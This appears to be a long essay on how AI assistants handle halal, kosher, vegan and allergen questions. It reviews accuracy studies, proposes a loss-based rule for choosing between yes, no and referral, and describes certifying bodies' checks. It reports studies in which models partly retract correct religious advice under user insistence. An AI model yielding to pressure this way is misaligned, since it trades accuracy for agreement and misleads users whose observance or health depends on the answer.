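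Two AI judges then score the conversation from −1, for counsel that runs against the user's tradition, to +1, for counsel that a wise companion in that tradition would endorse. They work from guidance that the researchers prepared for each dilemma from the tradition's own texts. These are the average scores after the push:

| Model | Faith unstated | Faith stated in one line | With a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
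| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

Stating the user's faith raised every model's score by at least 0.3. On the Muslim and Catholic dilemmas, the average across models rose from just below zero to +0.40. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it until told the user's faith. The same may be true of food questions, where an assistant may not mention the source of gelatine if it doesn't know the user is Muslim.

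The one-line statement of faith was less effective at keeping models from retracting correct advice. When the first answer was correct, models retracted part of it under pressure in 17 per cent of conversations where the faith was stated and 21 per cent where it was not. With the guide, the three best models retracted almost nothing. Plain insistence weakened every model's answers the most. False claims of religious authority had the least effect, and four of the five models gave answers that were as good or better after them.

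Some answers fail even though they state the religious rule correctly. A user who had decided to miss Friday prayer for a regular meeting asked how to make the arrangement work. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the prayer is a distinct communal obligation, but then added, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable". Kadous and colleagues count this as a failure because it turns a duty into a preference. An assistant could make the same mistake with food by explaining that gelatine from an unknown animal is doubtful and then telling the user to do whatever feels comfortable.

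People could disagree about how to score these conversations, because a model that sets religion aside at a user's request has not clearly made a mistake. No human graders scored the conversations, and one of the two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested. The judges did agree closely with each other, and reviewers who knew Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism audited samples of the material for those traditions. No one has tested whether a model gives way as easily on a fact about an emulsifier as on a moral question.

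Users can also mislead a model without pushing, by including a mistake in the question. Elmahjub and colleagues tested 51 such questions. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, set for a certain kind of advance purchase. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false premise in 4 of the 51 questions, GPT-5 in 9, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 44. Five of the nine models accepted it in more than 40 per cent of the questions, although the paper's abstract gives the number as six models.

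Food questions often contain such premises. A user might write, "This cheese uses microbial rennet, so it's kosher. How long do I wait before eating meat?" A model that answers only the question about waiting fails to correct the assumption that microbial rennet is enough to make the cheese kosher. The cheese would also need kosher supervision.

### Advice about allergies and diets

In an early study, *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) had ChatGPT write 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. They found that it was generally accurate but could produce harmful diets. According to a later review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, one of the errors was almond milk in a nut-free diet. Avoiding that error required no information about factories or suppliers, since the allergen is in the food's name. That version of ChatGPT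 is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current assistants.

*Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education* (December 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 on coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers damage to the gut. Experts graded the answers, and Gemini's were the most accurate. But the three models' misinformation rates ranged from 13.3 to 24.2 per cent, and the researchers concluded that patients should not use any of them unsupervised. Newer models have since replaced all three.

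*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group on vegetarian and vegan nutrition. In May 2026, the researchers put 58 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao through their ordinary websites. Five raters with training in clinical nutrition graded the 290 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. By majority vote, they judged 47 answers (16 per cent) potentially harmful. DeepSeek had the fewest, with 6, and Doubao the most, with 14, but the differences between assistants were not statistically significant.

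All 47 potentially harmful answers came from 14 of the 58 questions, and about two in three answers to those 14 were potentially harmful. The difficult questions included where vegans can get vitamin B12, whether seaweed is a good source of iodine, and how to feed an infant. Many of the faulty answers mixed correct information with dangerous vagueness rather than being plainly false. The iodine in seaweed, for example, varies so much that general advice to eat it can lead to too little or too much iodine. A good average score can therefore hide a small group of questions that assistants get wrong most of the time, and the same may be true of status questions.

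These three studies all tested general advice. None of them tested whether an assistant can tell if a particular packet is safe or vegan.

### Safety of named products

The study closest to a real status question is about skin allergies. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026) asked ChatGPT to name products that do not contain a given allergen. The products included shampoos, hair dyes, medicines and jewellery, but no food. The researchers collected the answers from GPT-4, without web search, between September 2023 and January 2024, although the study came out in November 2026.

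Researchers chose 30 allergens and five types of product for each, then asked ChatGPT to name five specific products of each type without the allergen. They worded each request three ways, for a total of 2,250 expected recommendations. Dermatologists looked up the ingredients of every product ChatGPT named, starting with the manufacturer's website. They confirmed that 79 per cent of the 2,250 were free of the allergen. Another 40 (1.8 per cent) contained it, and 45 (2 per cent) contained a related substance that can set off the same allergy. The dermatologists could not find the ingredients of 195 products, and in 188 cases ChatGPT gave general advice instead of naming a product.

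An error rate of 2 to 4 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison to random choice, which the study does not include. Many products do not contain any given allergen, so even a random choice would often be right. ChatGPT did much worse where the allergen is a normal part of the product. Nine of the 15 hair dyes it recommended for people allergic to para-phenylenediamine, a standard hair dye ingredient, contained the chemical. An assistant's record on food in general might likewise be a poor guide to its answers about gelatine in gummy sweets or milk in dark chocolate.

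The 195 products without a traceable ingredient list are also a problem, because ChatGPT presented them as suitable when the dermatologists could not establish that they were. A count of proven errors would leave them out. Together with the 85 products that contained the allergen or a related substance, they make up 280 of the 2,062 products that ChatGPT named, or roughly one in seven.

The researchers also repeated the requests that had produced no product names, and ChatGPT then named 139 more products. The dermatologists could not trace the ingredients of 46 of these, or 33 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of the products named on the first attempt. The researchers did not formally analyse the effect of asking again, but it seems that ChatGPT's first response, naming no product, was often the right one. A user who keeps asking until the assistant names something may get a less reliable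 answer.

Assistants gave a confirmed safe recommendation 85 per cent of the time when asked only for products without the allergen, but 77 per cent of the time when the user said they had the allergy. The rate was lower mainly because ChatGPT more often declined to name a product. The wordings also differed in several other ways, so the mention of an allergy may not be the cause.

An assistant with web search could now open the ingredient lists that the dermatologists used, and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But checking answers against ingredient lists would be too lenient for halal or kosher questions, because an ingredient list is often not enough to determine whether a product is halal or kosher.

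### Kosher status and web search

There is a prominent warning about AI answers to kosher questions, but no measurement of their accuracy. A post on YeahThatsKosher tells readers not to trust ChatGPT, Claude or Google about restaurants, hotels or products, and says that AI tools regularly get kosher information wrong. It describes no test and no specific case of an assistant giving a wrong kosher answer. Its two examples of errors come from Google's AI search summaries, which advertised non-existent daily specials at a restaurant in Montana and said that another restaurant served brunch on a day when it did not. Dani Klein, who wrote the post, also has an interest in the matter, because he runs KosherNearMe, an app that competes with assistants for the same questions and that the post repeatedly recommends.

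Klein mainly argues that language models have no live connection to certification records and answer from old training data. Klein overlooks web search, which an assistant can use to find a certifying body's current list.

Search does not remove the risk, as some of Klein's other examples show. In February 2025 the certifying body Kosher Miami withdrew its certification from two establishments after finding that they had been using uncertified cheese. Older articles that describe such places as kosher may stay online for years. Hotels issue a press release when they launch a kosher dining programme and may say nothing when they end it. An assistant that finds only the press release can be just as wrong as one that relies on its training, and its answer may look more convincing because it includes a link.

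Research on abstention contradicts Klein's further claim that a model "has no mechanism to flag its own uncertainty". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied "I don't know" to nine in ten Arabic questions when the prompt told it to, and Gemini 4 Argon seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a general knowledge question. But a user who asks about a restaurant still cannot tell from a confident reply whether the assistant checked the current certificate or guessed.

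## How sure should an assistant be before it says yes?

An assistant rarely has proof that a food is halal, kosher, vegan or free of an allergen, so it would almost never say yes if it waited for certainty. But saying yes whenever a food is more likely than not to be acceptable would mislead many people. The right level of confidence lies in between, and depends on how badly a false yes or a false no would affect the person asking. A false no tells them that something is forbidden or unsafe when it is allowed or safe.

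These costs differ between observances, partly because Islam and Judaism have their own rules for acting in doubt.

### Doubt and unwitting error in Islam

In a well-known saying translated in Abu Amina Elias' *Hadith on Law* (2011), the Prophet Muhammad says that the lawful is clear and the unlawful is clear, and that between them are doubtful matters which many people do not understand. Someone who avoids the doubtful matters protects their religion and honour, while someone who does not is like a shepherd who pastures a flock so close to a king's reserve that it nearly grazes inside. A Muslim who follows this advice wants to know when a food's status is in doubt. If an assistant says yes without good grounds, that person loses the chance to avoid the food, even if its emulsifier turns out to have come from palm oil rather than animal fat.

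Scholars are more lenient about food that someone has already eaten. In *The ruling of eating meat presumably halal then syubha strikes*, Malaysia's Mufti of Federal Territory's Office ruled that people were forgiven for eating imported meat before reports spread that its halal logo might be forged. It cited a Quranic verse that places no blame on people for mistakes, only for what their hearts intend. IslamWeb's *Eating Haram Food Unintentionally* (2022) tells someone who had eaten at a restaurant after hearing it was halal that the past meals were no sin, but that they should stop eating there. DarulIftaBirmingham's *Eating haram food unintentionally* finds no sin even in the case of a family who ate chocolate containing pork gelatine without reading the ingredients.

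People who ask an assistant about a food are trying to avoid the food as well as the blame for eating it, so a false yes matters to a Muslim even if the mistake is forgiven. The Malaysian office's forgiveness also depended on the packaging having carried a halal logo, and the office warned that eating forbidden or doubtful food darkens the heart. A scholar at About Islam told someone who had eaten bacon by mistake to ask for forgiveness and to eat only at trusted places in future.

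The Malaysian ruling also covers what to assume before anyone eats. Meat counts as forbidden until someone establishes that the slaughter was valid. Once a recognised body has certified the meat, it counts as halal until evidence shows otherwise. An assistant might be equally unsure about uncertified chicken from an unknown supplier and certified chicken that is the subject of an online rumour, but under the ruling only the certified chicken is presumed halal.

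### Doubt in Jewish law

Jewish law settles doubtful facts in a set order. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Sefeika (I)*, a lesson from a religious college in Israel, the best evidence is a witness with first-hand knowledge. Failing that, the law looks to indicators such as what is true in most cases and the thing's last known state. If these do not help, a doubt about biblical law calls for strictness, while a doubt about rabbinic law allows leniency.

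Two overlapping doubts about the same food also allow leniency. Suppose a piece of meat that may be forbidden falls into a vat of kosher food and nobody can find it. Someone who eats from the vat breaks the law only if the meat was forbidden and they eat that piece, so they may eat from it.

An assistant that knew only these general principles could still go wrong, because they have exceptions. The ban on cheese made without Jewish supervision is rabbinic, but the usual leniency in doubtful cases does not extend to a cheese sauce of unknown status. OU Halacha's *Does Safek D'rabbanan L'kula Apply to Gevinas Akum?* explains that cheese is an exception because the rabbis who banned it treated the presence of animal rennet as certain. OK Kosher's *What is Bitul?* adds that someone who cannot work out the volumes in a mixture is ignorant of the facts, which is different from having a doubtful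 case in the legal sense. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has not looked up whether a product is certified cannot treat its own ignorance as grounds for leniency.

Jewish law can disregard a small amount of a forbidden ingredient, such as the stray milk in the crackers described earlier. This is called nullification. Besides the one-in-sixty measure, the Steinsaltz Center (2019) gives a second test from the Talmud, in which a non-Jewish expert cook tastes the mixture. A rabbi at the certifying body Star-K permitted a caller's soup that had touched dairy foil after establishing that there was sixty times as much soup as foil and residue. But that contact was accidental, and neither Star-K nor OK Kosher certifies products that depend on nullification. An assistant that correctly says an accidental trace leaves a pot of soup kosher would be wrong to conclude that a factory may add the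 same ingredient on purpose.

How much checking a person needs can also depend on the person, so two observant Jews could need different answers about the same jar of sauerkraut. Jewish Action recounts a written ruling about insects in sauerkraut by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century. European cabbage was heavily infested at the time, but in the United States pesticides had demonstrably reduced the problem to an acceptable level. Feinstein concluded that people could presume that growers had used pesticides effectively, and could therefore eat the sauerkraut without inspecting it. He added that an exceptionally conscientious person should verify that proper oversight was in place.

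Price, the OU Kosher rabbi who discusses the ruling in the article, also concludes from it that even where the law allows reliance on a presumption, a certifying body must make sure that the systems work, because it takes responsibility for the product. An assistant that answers thousands of strangers is more like the certifying body than the shopper, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than someone deciding for themselves.

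Giving bad advice is also wrong in itself. The Bible forbids placing a stumbling block before the blind, and the Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary quoted in Sefaria's *In Front of a Blind Man*, takes "blind" to include anyone who lacks knowledge of the matter at hand. Its first example is about lineage but closely resembles a question about food. Someone who is asked whether a man's daughter may marry into the priesthood must not answer that she is "kosher" if she is not. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, later authorities disagree about whether the adviser breaks the ban only if the other person goes on to sin, or whether creating the hazard is enough. On the second view, calling a non-kosher cheese kosher is wrong even if the questioner never eats it.

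### Vegetarians and vegans

Sixteen Hindu vegetarians took a much harsher view of accidental eating in *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises L.L.C.* (2011), a case before the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. By their account, two of them ordered vegetarian samosas from an Indian restaurant in August 2009 and explained that the group was strictly vegetarian. An employee told them not to worry, because the restaurant did not make meat samosas. Staff reassured them when they collected the tray, which they said had "VEG samosas" written on top. After eating some, members of the group grew suspicious and phoned the restaurant, which again said it made no meat samosas. They kept eating for a while, then took the rest back and learned that the samosas contained meat. The restaurant said staff had mixed up two orders.

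The sixteen plaintiffs believed they had suffered a serious spiritual injury. They told the court that their religion does not excuse eating meat by accident, and that they would have to travel to the Ganges for a purification ceremony. Other Hindus may see the matter differently, and under the fatwas (scholars' answers to questioners) described above, a Muslim who had eaten forbidden meat after the same assurances would have committed no sin.

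A true statement about food can lead to a false belief. In 1990 McDonald's announced that it would stop cooking its fries in beef fat and use only vegetable oil (CBS News, *McDonald's Settles Beef Over Fries*). The fries still contained beef flavouring, and vegetarians began to sue in 2001. Accounts differ over what the company had told customers. CNN/Money's *McDonald's fries cost $10M* (2002) reports that it apologised for describing the fries and hash browns as vegetarian. CBS News quotes an apology for not providing "complete information" and reports that the company denied ever calling its American fries vegetarian. Either way, many people would take "cooked in vegetable oil" to mean "vegetarian", and an assistant could make the same mistake.

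How much a false yes matters to a vegan depends on why they are vegan. The Vegan Society defines veganism as avoiding the exploitation of animals "as far as is possible and practicable". By that definition, someone who asked in good faith and then ate a biscuit containing milk powder is still vegan. But they have paid for a product of dairy farming, which they wanted to avoid, and some would be very upset. Those who are vegan mainly for environmental reasons might mind one biscuit much less. The word "practicable" also limits how much checking a vegan needs to do. Many would think that phoning to ask about the carrier in a flavouring is more than their commitment requires.

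### Allergies

Celia Marsh, who was allergic to milk, died on 27 December 2017 after eating a "super veg rainbow flatbread" from Pret a Manger in Bath. Anaphylaxis UK's *Prevention of Future of Death report following Celia Marsh inquest* (2022) quotes the coroner's conclusion that the flatbread contained a coconut yoghurt alternative marked "dairy free", one ingredient of which had been contaminated with milk protein during manufacture. The yoghurt's maker had documents that flagged the risk but did not warn its customers.

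Marsh's husband told the inquest that she would not eat anything unless she felt sure it was safe. Leigh Day's *Family of Celia Marsh call for greater transparency and accountability* (2022), from the law firm that represented her family, reports that she had nearly died from a reaction to a marshmallow bar a few months before her death. The managing director of Planet Coconut, the yoghurt's British manufacturer, told the inquest that she had relied on verbal assurances that the ingredient was dairy-free, although its bags were labelled as coming from a factory that handled milk. Pret in turn relied on Planet Coconut, and Marsh relied on the label. An assistant that searched for the wrap that day would probably have found the same dairy-free claim and could have repeated it in good faith.

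Religious law can permit food on a presumption and forgive an honest mistake, but milk protein can still harm an allergic person in either case. The Food Standards Agency's reply to the coroner, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2023), therefore sets a strict test for "free from" claims, requiring that the best available method find none of the allergen. Few of the facts an assistant can look up about a product come close to meeting that standard.

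### What a false no costs

Unnecessary caution is easy to overlook, because someone who skips a permitted food seldom finds out it was permitted. The smallest harm is usually a missed snack, but the harm is greater for a traveller with nothing else to eat, or for a child with several allergies whose diet is already narrow. A guest who refuses a colleague's food because of a wrong answer may offend the host, and one who keeps getting such answers may stop accepting invitations.

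Too much caution can harm people with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person is tormented by the fear of having sinned. An assistant that answered every question about a packet with some remote way pork might have got into it would feed that fear. Islamic and Jewish traditions both recognise limits to how far people need to search. The Malaysian ruling quotes the medieval scholar Ibn Hazm's maxim that people need not ask about what is hidden from them. Queens Jewish Link's *Being Extra Stringent* describes a dispute over whether scrupulous Jews should refuse food that is kosher only through nullification, and reports that many contemporary authorities tell them they may eat it.

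Wrongly calling halal food forbidden can also be a religious error, so "no" is not automatically the safe answer. Verse 16:116 of the Quran condemns people who falsely declare things lawful or unlawful.

Too much caution also hurts sellers. If a friend wrongly warns someone off a bakery, the bakery loses one customer, but an assistant may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, and the baker may never learn why sales have fallen. Users who notice that an assistant objects to nearly everything may also stop asking it, or ignore it when it is right.

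### A rule for choosing between yes, no and referral

A simple rule combines these losses. Let p be the chance, given everything the assistant knows, that the food complies with the user's observance or is free of the allergen. Let L be the loss from a false yes and m the loss from a false no. The assistant can also make a referral, which means it declines to answer, names someone who can settle the question, and says what to ask them. A referral carries a loss r, mostly in time and trouble. The units do not matter, because only the ratios between the losses affect the result.

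| Answer | Cost if the food complies | Cost if it does not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | L | (1 − p) × L |
| No | m | 0 | p × m |
| Referral | r | r | r |

The assistant should choose the answer that does the least harm on average. Let p be the probability that "yes" is correct, L the harm from a wrong yes, and m the harm from a wrong no. If the assistant can only say yes or no, yes is better when (1 − p) × L is less than p × m, which is the same as p being greater than L / (L + m).

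If the assistant can refer the question to someone else, a yes must also have a lower expected loss than a referral. This requires (1 − p) × L < r, or p > 1 − r/L. A no has a lower expected loss than a referral when p × m < r, or p < r/m. The assistant should refer the question when p is between those two values.

Suppose that a false yes does 100 units of harm, a false no does 5 and a referral, such as a phone call, does 1. Let p be the probability that yes is the correct answer. If the assistant can only answer yes or no, it should say yes when p is above 100/105, or about 95 per cent. If it can also refer, it should say yes only when p is above 99 per cent, say no only when p is below 20 per cent, and refer in between. At a p of 97 per cent, for example, a yes does 3 units of harm on average, a no does 4.85 and a referral does 1, so the assistant should refer.

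The bar for a yes moves a long way with L. This table keeps m at 5 and r at 1:

| Cost of a false yes (L) | Bar for yes without referral | Bar for yes with referral |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 95% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.99% |

The threshold for saying no is 20 per cent in every row because it depends only on the harm of a false no and the inconvenience of a referral. When p is low, the assistant is choosing between ruling out a food that is probably unacceptable anyway and taking time to make sure.

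If p is 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent threshold, the rule favours leaving the food alone. It doesn't justify telling a Muslim that the food is haram, which would be untrue about one time in seven. A no under the rule is advice not to eat the food, which an assistant can give without claiming to know that the food is forbidden.

Referral is worthwhile only if its burden on the user, r, is small enough. With L at 100 and m at 5, referral is never the best choice once r exceeds about 4.8, whatever the value of p. It also stops being the best choice if the food is easy to replace. When a shop has ten other kinds of biscuit, skipping a doubtful packet may be less trouble for the user than a phone call, and the sensible advice is to buy a packet with a certification mark.

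A high confidence threshold is also harder to meet than it seems, because every doubtful ingredient has to be acceptable. If a packet lists three such ingredients, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being halal, the chance that all three are halal is only about 86 per cent. An assistant that checked them one at a time and found each "very likely fine" could say yes even though the chance that the whole product is halal is well below the threshold.

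### Who decides how much a false yes costs

The user should supply the rule's value for L, since the user bears the consequences of a mistake. Few people could put a number on L directly, but they can say how many phone calls they would make to avoid eating the food by mistake once. If each call counts as 1, someone who would make a hundred calls has an L of 100, while someone who would make ten has an L of 10 and can accept a yes when the assistant is 90 per cent sure.

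The number of questions matters too. A person who received three yeses a day, each exactly at the 99 per cent bar, would eat something forbidden about eleven times a year. In practice many of the answers would be safer than that, but an observant user might still decide from the yearly figure that a 99 per cent bar is too low.

Often the assistant knows only that someone has asked whether a food is dairy-free. Suppose nine in ten people who ask this are vegans or dislike milk, with an L of 20, and one in ten has a dangerous allergy, with an L of 10,000. The average L is then 1,018, so the assistant should be about 99.9 per cent sure before it says yes to anyone. The one-in-ten share is invented, but even a small group with a severe allergy can account for most of the average. Asking whether the user has an allergy would let the assistant give a more useful answer to users who don't.

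The company that runs the assistant should weigh the user's losses, not its own. A death from an allergic reaction could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas a Muslim who unknowingly eats pork gelatine will probably never complain. A company that counted only its own losses would set L far too low for religious and ethical questions. Or it might worry so much about liability that it answered almost nothing, since a false no doesn't harm it either.

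Disclosure also matters in law. In the samosa case, the court held that the plaintiffs could recover the cost of purification only if the restaurant could reasonably have foreseen it at the time of sale. The plaintiffs had at least told the restaurant they were strict vegetarians. A user who writes "I keep kosher" gives an assistant similar notice of what is at stake.

### Can anyone put a price on conscience?

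A believer might object to the whole calculation, because keeping kosher is a duty and a person doesn't weigh a duty against the inconvenience of a phone call. Treating a breach as infinitely bad would respect this view, but it would raise the bar for a yes to 100 per cent, which neither Jewish nor Islamic law requires. No assistant could then say yes about a packet, and no one could eat sauerkraut on Feinstein's terms.

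Courts have had mixed experience putting a dollar value on spiritual injury. The New Jersey judges rejected the vegetarians' consumer fraud claim because the cost of curing a spiritual injury was not a loss of money or property. They also rejected the product liability claim because the samosas were safe to eat. But they revived the claim that the restaurant had broken an express promise. They relied on an earlier case about incomplete Jewish funeral services, in which a claim could not be dismissed just because damages for distress were hard to calculate. They sent the case back without putting a figure on the injury.

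McDonald's denied liability in its *Settlement Agreement* (2002) but agreed to apologise and pay $10 million to charities. Vegetarian organisations were to receive 60 per cent, Hindu and Sikh ones 20 per cent, and children's nutrition or hunger charities and groups teaching about kosher food 10 per cent each. The settlement covered everyone in the United States who had eaten the chain's food since July 1990 and objected to eating beef or meat for religious, ethical or health reasons. Of these people, only those who had brought the case were to receive money, in payments of up to $4,000. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told CBS News that the apology and the disclosure of ingredients mattered most to his clients. The $10 million therefore can't be used to estimate the harm to one person who unknowingly ate something they objected to.

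An assistant that says yes without being certain is judging how bad a wrong yes is compared with the trouble of checking, even if nobody has stated that judgement. If it says yes at 90 per cent confidence when it could refer the user to someone who can check, it is treating one breach as no worse than ten phone calls. Writing that ratio down at least allows a user or a rabbi to object to it.

A better answer to the objection is to let each tradition define what p measures. It should be the chance that the food complies with the tradition's rule, not the chance that it contains no forbidden particle. Soup with a nullified trace of dairy complies, and so does American sauerkraut under Feinstein's presumption, even though some jar somewhere probably contains an insect. Under the Malaysian ruling, the fact that most meat in the area comes from halal slaughterhouses isn't enough to make uncertified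 meat halal, because someone must establish that the slaughter was valid. The assistant should first ask what evidence the tradition accepts as sufficient, and then estimate how likely it is that this evidence exists. L then covers the remaining risk that the assistant has the facts or the rule wrong. Believers already accept that kind of risk when they trust a shopkeeper or a waiter.

### When the assistant's confidence is wrong

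The calculation works only if p is accurate. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies, so when it is 99 per cent sure, it is right about 99 times in 100. Suppose a badly calibrated model is right only 90 times in 100 at that level. With L at 100, each yes then carries an average loss of 10, ten times the loss from the referral that seemed safe to skip.

The halal label study by Fauzan and colleagues shows that a confidence threshold means little on its own, because different models can have very different error rates at the same threshold. The researchers simulated a warehouse that accepted a food product if a model was at least 85 per cent confident it was halal, rejected it if the model was at least that confident it was forbidden, and otherwise checked the supplier's documents. They did not calibrate the confidence scores. Their own system accepted 49 per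 cent of the products, and 0.8 per cent of those it accepted were not halal. A simpler classifier accepted 36 per cent, of which 4.1 per cent were not halal, and another accepted only 22 per cent, all of them halal.

With the example costs, the average yes is four times as expensive as a referral at an error rate of 4.1 per cent, and slightly cheaper at 0.8 per cent. But even the 0.8 per cent is an average over everything the system cleared. The system was probably wrong more often about products that only just passed 85 per cent than about those near 100, so some of the products near 85 should have gone to the document check.

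A threshold that works on familiar products may also fail on unfamiliar ones. Fauzan and colleagues withheld one type of ingredient wording at a time from training and tested the models on it. The accuracy of the simple text classifiers fell from about 86 per cent to between 62 and 78 per cent. Assistants are much more capable, but they too will get questions about small brands and regional products that were rare in their training. Developers would need to check calibration separately for such products and for each observance.

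Even a model that is good at judging evidence can become overconfident if it counts the same evidence twice. The samosa buyers received several assurances, all from one restaurant that was wrong about its own order. Celia Marsh's wrap passed through a manufacturer and a retailer, yet the dairy-free claim rested on what one person had told the manufacturer. Likewise, an assistant that finds six websites that say a sweet is vegan may have found only copies of the maker's description. It should raise p only for evidence that would probably have looked different if the food didn't comply, such as a certifying body's own inspection or a laboratory test.

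### When nobody can be reached

The rule so far holds only if a referral always settles the matter, but a manufacturer's helpline may be closed or a rabbi may not reply in time. Let s be the chance that the user gets an answer in time, and suppose that otherwise they fall back on the better of yes and no. The same rule then applies with r replaced by r/s. In the example, an even chance of an answer raises this value from 1 to 2, which lowers the bar for a yes from 99 to 98 per cent and raises the bar for a no from 20 to 40 per cent. If the chance of an answer is below about 21 per cent, referral is no longer worth trying, and the bar for a yes returns to the original 95 per cent.

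The assistant should be more willing to say yes when nobody is available to ask, because the only alternative is to give up the food. A Muslim who follows the hadith on doubtful matters would give it up, as would an observant Jew with an unresolved doubt about biblical law. If the assistant knows this about the user, it should follow the tradition's default instead of the 95 per cent bar. With a severe allergy and an L of 10,000, the bar is 99.95 per cent even without referral, so the advice will nearly always be to eat something else.

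If a hungry traveller is stranded overnight with only one doubtful sandwich, the harm of a false no might be 50 instead of 5, and the assistant would need to be only about 67 per cent sure to say yes. When someone's life is in danger, Islamic and Jewish law permit even food that is certainly forbidden. But if the traveller has a severe milk allergy, the sandwich itself could be life-threatening, and going hungry until morning is usually safer.

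## When should an assistant send the user to a certifying body?

A referral helps only if the certifying body knows something the assistant doesn't. It often does, because its inspectors have read the supplier list and walked through the factory. But it has this information only for the products it certifies, and it judges them by its own rules, which other certifying bodies may reject.

### What a certifying body knows

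OU Kosher's *Steps for Kosher Certification* describes the process at the largest kosher agency. After a company applies, a field representative visits its plant and reports to headquarters. A rabbi there reviews the report and tells the company whether OU Kosher can certify its products and any changes it may have to make. They then sign a contract, and OU Kosher approves the labels that will carry its mark. The mark is a registered trademark, so nobody may print it without written permission.

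The contract lists the ingredients the plant may use and the products that may carry the mark, with each product's category. If the plant also makes non-kosher or dairy food, the contract adds instructions for separating the lines or ritually purging them. Field representatives return unannounced to check that the plant is following the contract.

These checks cover facts that an ingredient list leaves out. A packet may list only "natural flavouring", but OU Kosher explains that one flavouring can have 30 components, some of which are themselves flavourings, so certifying it can mean researching more than a hundred ingredients. If a yogurt application lists neither gelatine nor carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, OU Kosher's staff ask the company what is missing.

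In return for this access, OU Kosher promises to keep trade secrets, and it publishes its conclusion but not the supplier list behind it. An assistant can learn from OU Kosher that a biscuit is pareve, but a Muslim who wants to know whether the flavouring was dissolved in alcohol still has to ask the maker.

Halal bodies run similar checks. MUIS, the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore, requires documents for every raw material and at least two or three Muslim staff at each premises, and it continues to inspect after certification. In Britain, HMC, the Halal Monitoring Committee, puts numbered labels on meat from the point of slaughter and sends monitors to shops and restaurants almost daily to check that the meat on sale traces back to those labels. Nobody can tell how a chicken died by examining the cooked meat, so only a record of this kind can settle the question.

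If a company breaks the rules, the certifying body can withdraw its certificate. In January 2026, inspectors in the Malaysian state of Melaka found cleaning brushes that looked like pig bristle at a factory that makes coffee and biscuits. A laboratory confirmed in March that they were pig bristle, according to Free Malaysia Today's *2 Melaka food makers ordered to recall products after halal certs revoked* (2026). Around the start of April, the state's Islamic religious department revoked the certificates of two manufacturers and ordered both to recall the products they had distributed and ritually cleanse their equipment before reapplying. No ingredient list would have mentioned the brushes. But the dates suggest the certificate stayed valid for about two months after inspectors first saw them, so a product can have a current certificate even when inspectors already suspect a problem.

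### What an assistant can look up itself

Many certifying bodies publish what they have certified. OU Kosher has a product search, and the Orthodox Union's *OU Apps for iPhone and Android!* describes a 2026 app that adds a barcode scanner, product alerts and a question line. Malaysia's Department of Islamic Development, JAKIM, runs an official halal portal and recommends the app Verify Halal, which uses data from foreign certifying bodies that JAKIM recognises.

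Since 1 October 2025, MUIS has issued restaurants in Singapore with halal certificates that carry a QR code (MUIS, 2025). Malay Mail (2025) reports that outlets with the old paper version had until March 2026 to switch. The new certificate shows the restaurant's name and address but no expiry date, which customers find by scanning the code to open the current record (MUIS, *A Restaurant that I visited displayed a Halal certificate without expiry date*). An assistant therefore can't confirm from a photograph of the certificate that it is still valid. It has to open the linked page or ask the user to scan the code, and then check that the address on the record matches the user's location.

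An assistant with web access should make these checks before it refers anyone. Under the threshold rule in the previous section, a referral is worthwhile only if it takes the user little effort, and a lookup by the assistant takes almost none. Some registers work only through an app or a barcode, so for those the assistant can name the register and tell the user what to search for.

Register entries need careful reading. Kosher London Beth Din (KLBD), the kosher agency of a London rabbinical court, has an app that returns a "YES" or "NO" for food sold in Britain. *The Jewish Chronicle* reports, in *New feature on kosher checking app allows users to scan supermarket products*, that the app can now use AI to help identify a product from a photograph. KLBD explains on its register that "NO" can mean either that the product may contain non-kosher ingredients or share a line with them, or that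 the manufacturer gave KLBD too little information. An assistant that turned every "NO" into "this isn't kosher" would therefore give some users a wrong answer.

A "YES" can also rest on different amounts of checking. KLBD inspects the factory and holds the company to a contract when it certifies a product. Its food technologists check products it only approves mainly by corresponding with the manufacturer, according to KLBD's *Answers to Common Kashrut Questions* (2019).

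The assistant should report which body made the entry, which product or branch it covers, the category, the date of the lookup and the expiry date if the register gives one. Small differences in a product's name can reverse the answer. In July 2026, K-COR warned that "Protein Pop Plus" drinks carried an unauthorised OU mark and were not kosher, while the ordinary "Protein Pop" drinks were kosher and dairy. An entry for one ingredient also doesn't cover the whole product. After a dispute over a chicken ham and cheese sandwich sold at a Malaysian university, JAKIM explained that certified meat did not make the sandwich certified (Free Malaysia Today, *Halal certification of meat doesn’t apply to entire sandwich, says Jakim*, 2025). A useful reply might be: "I checked OU Kosher's list today. The plain biscuits are listed as dairy, but I found no entry for the chocolate ones in your photo."

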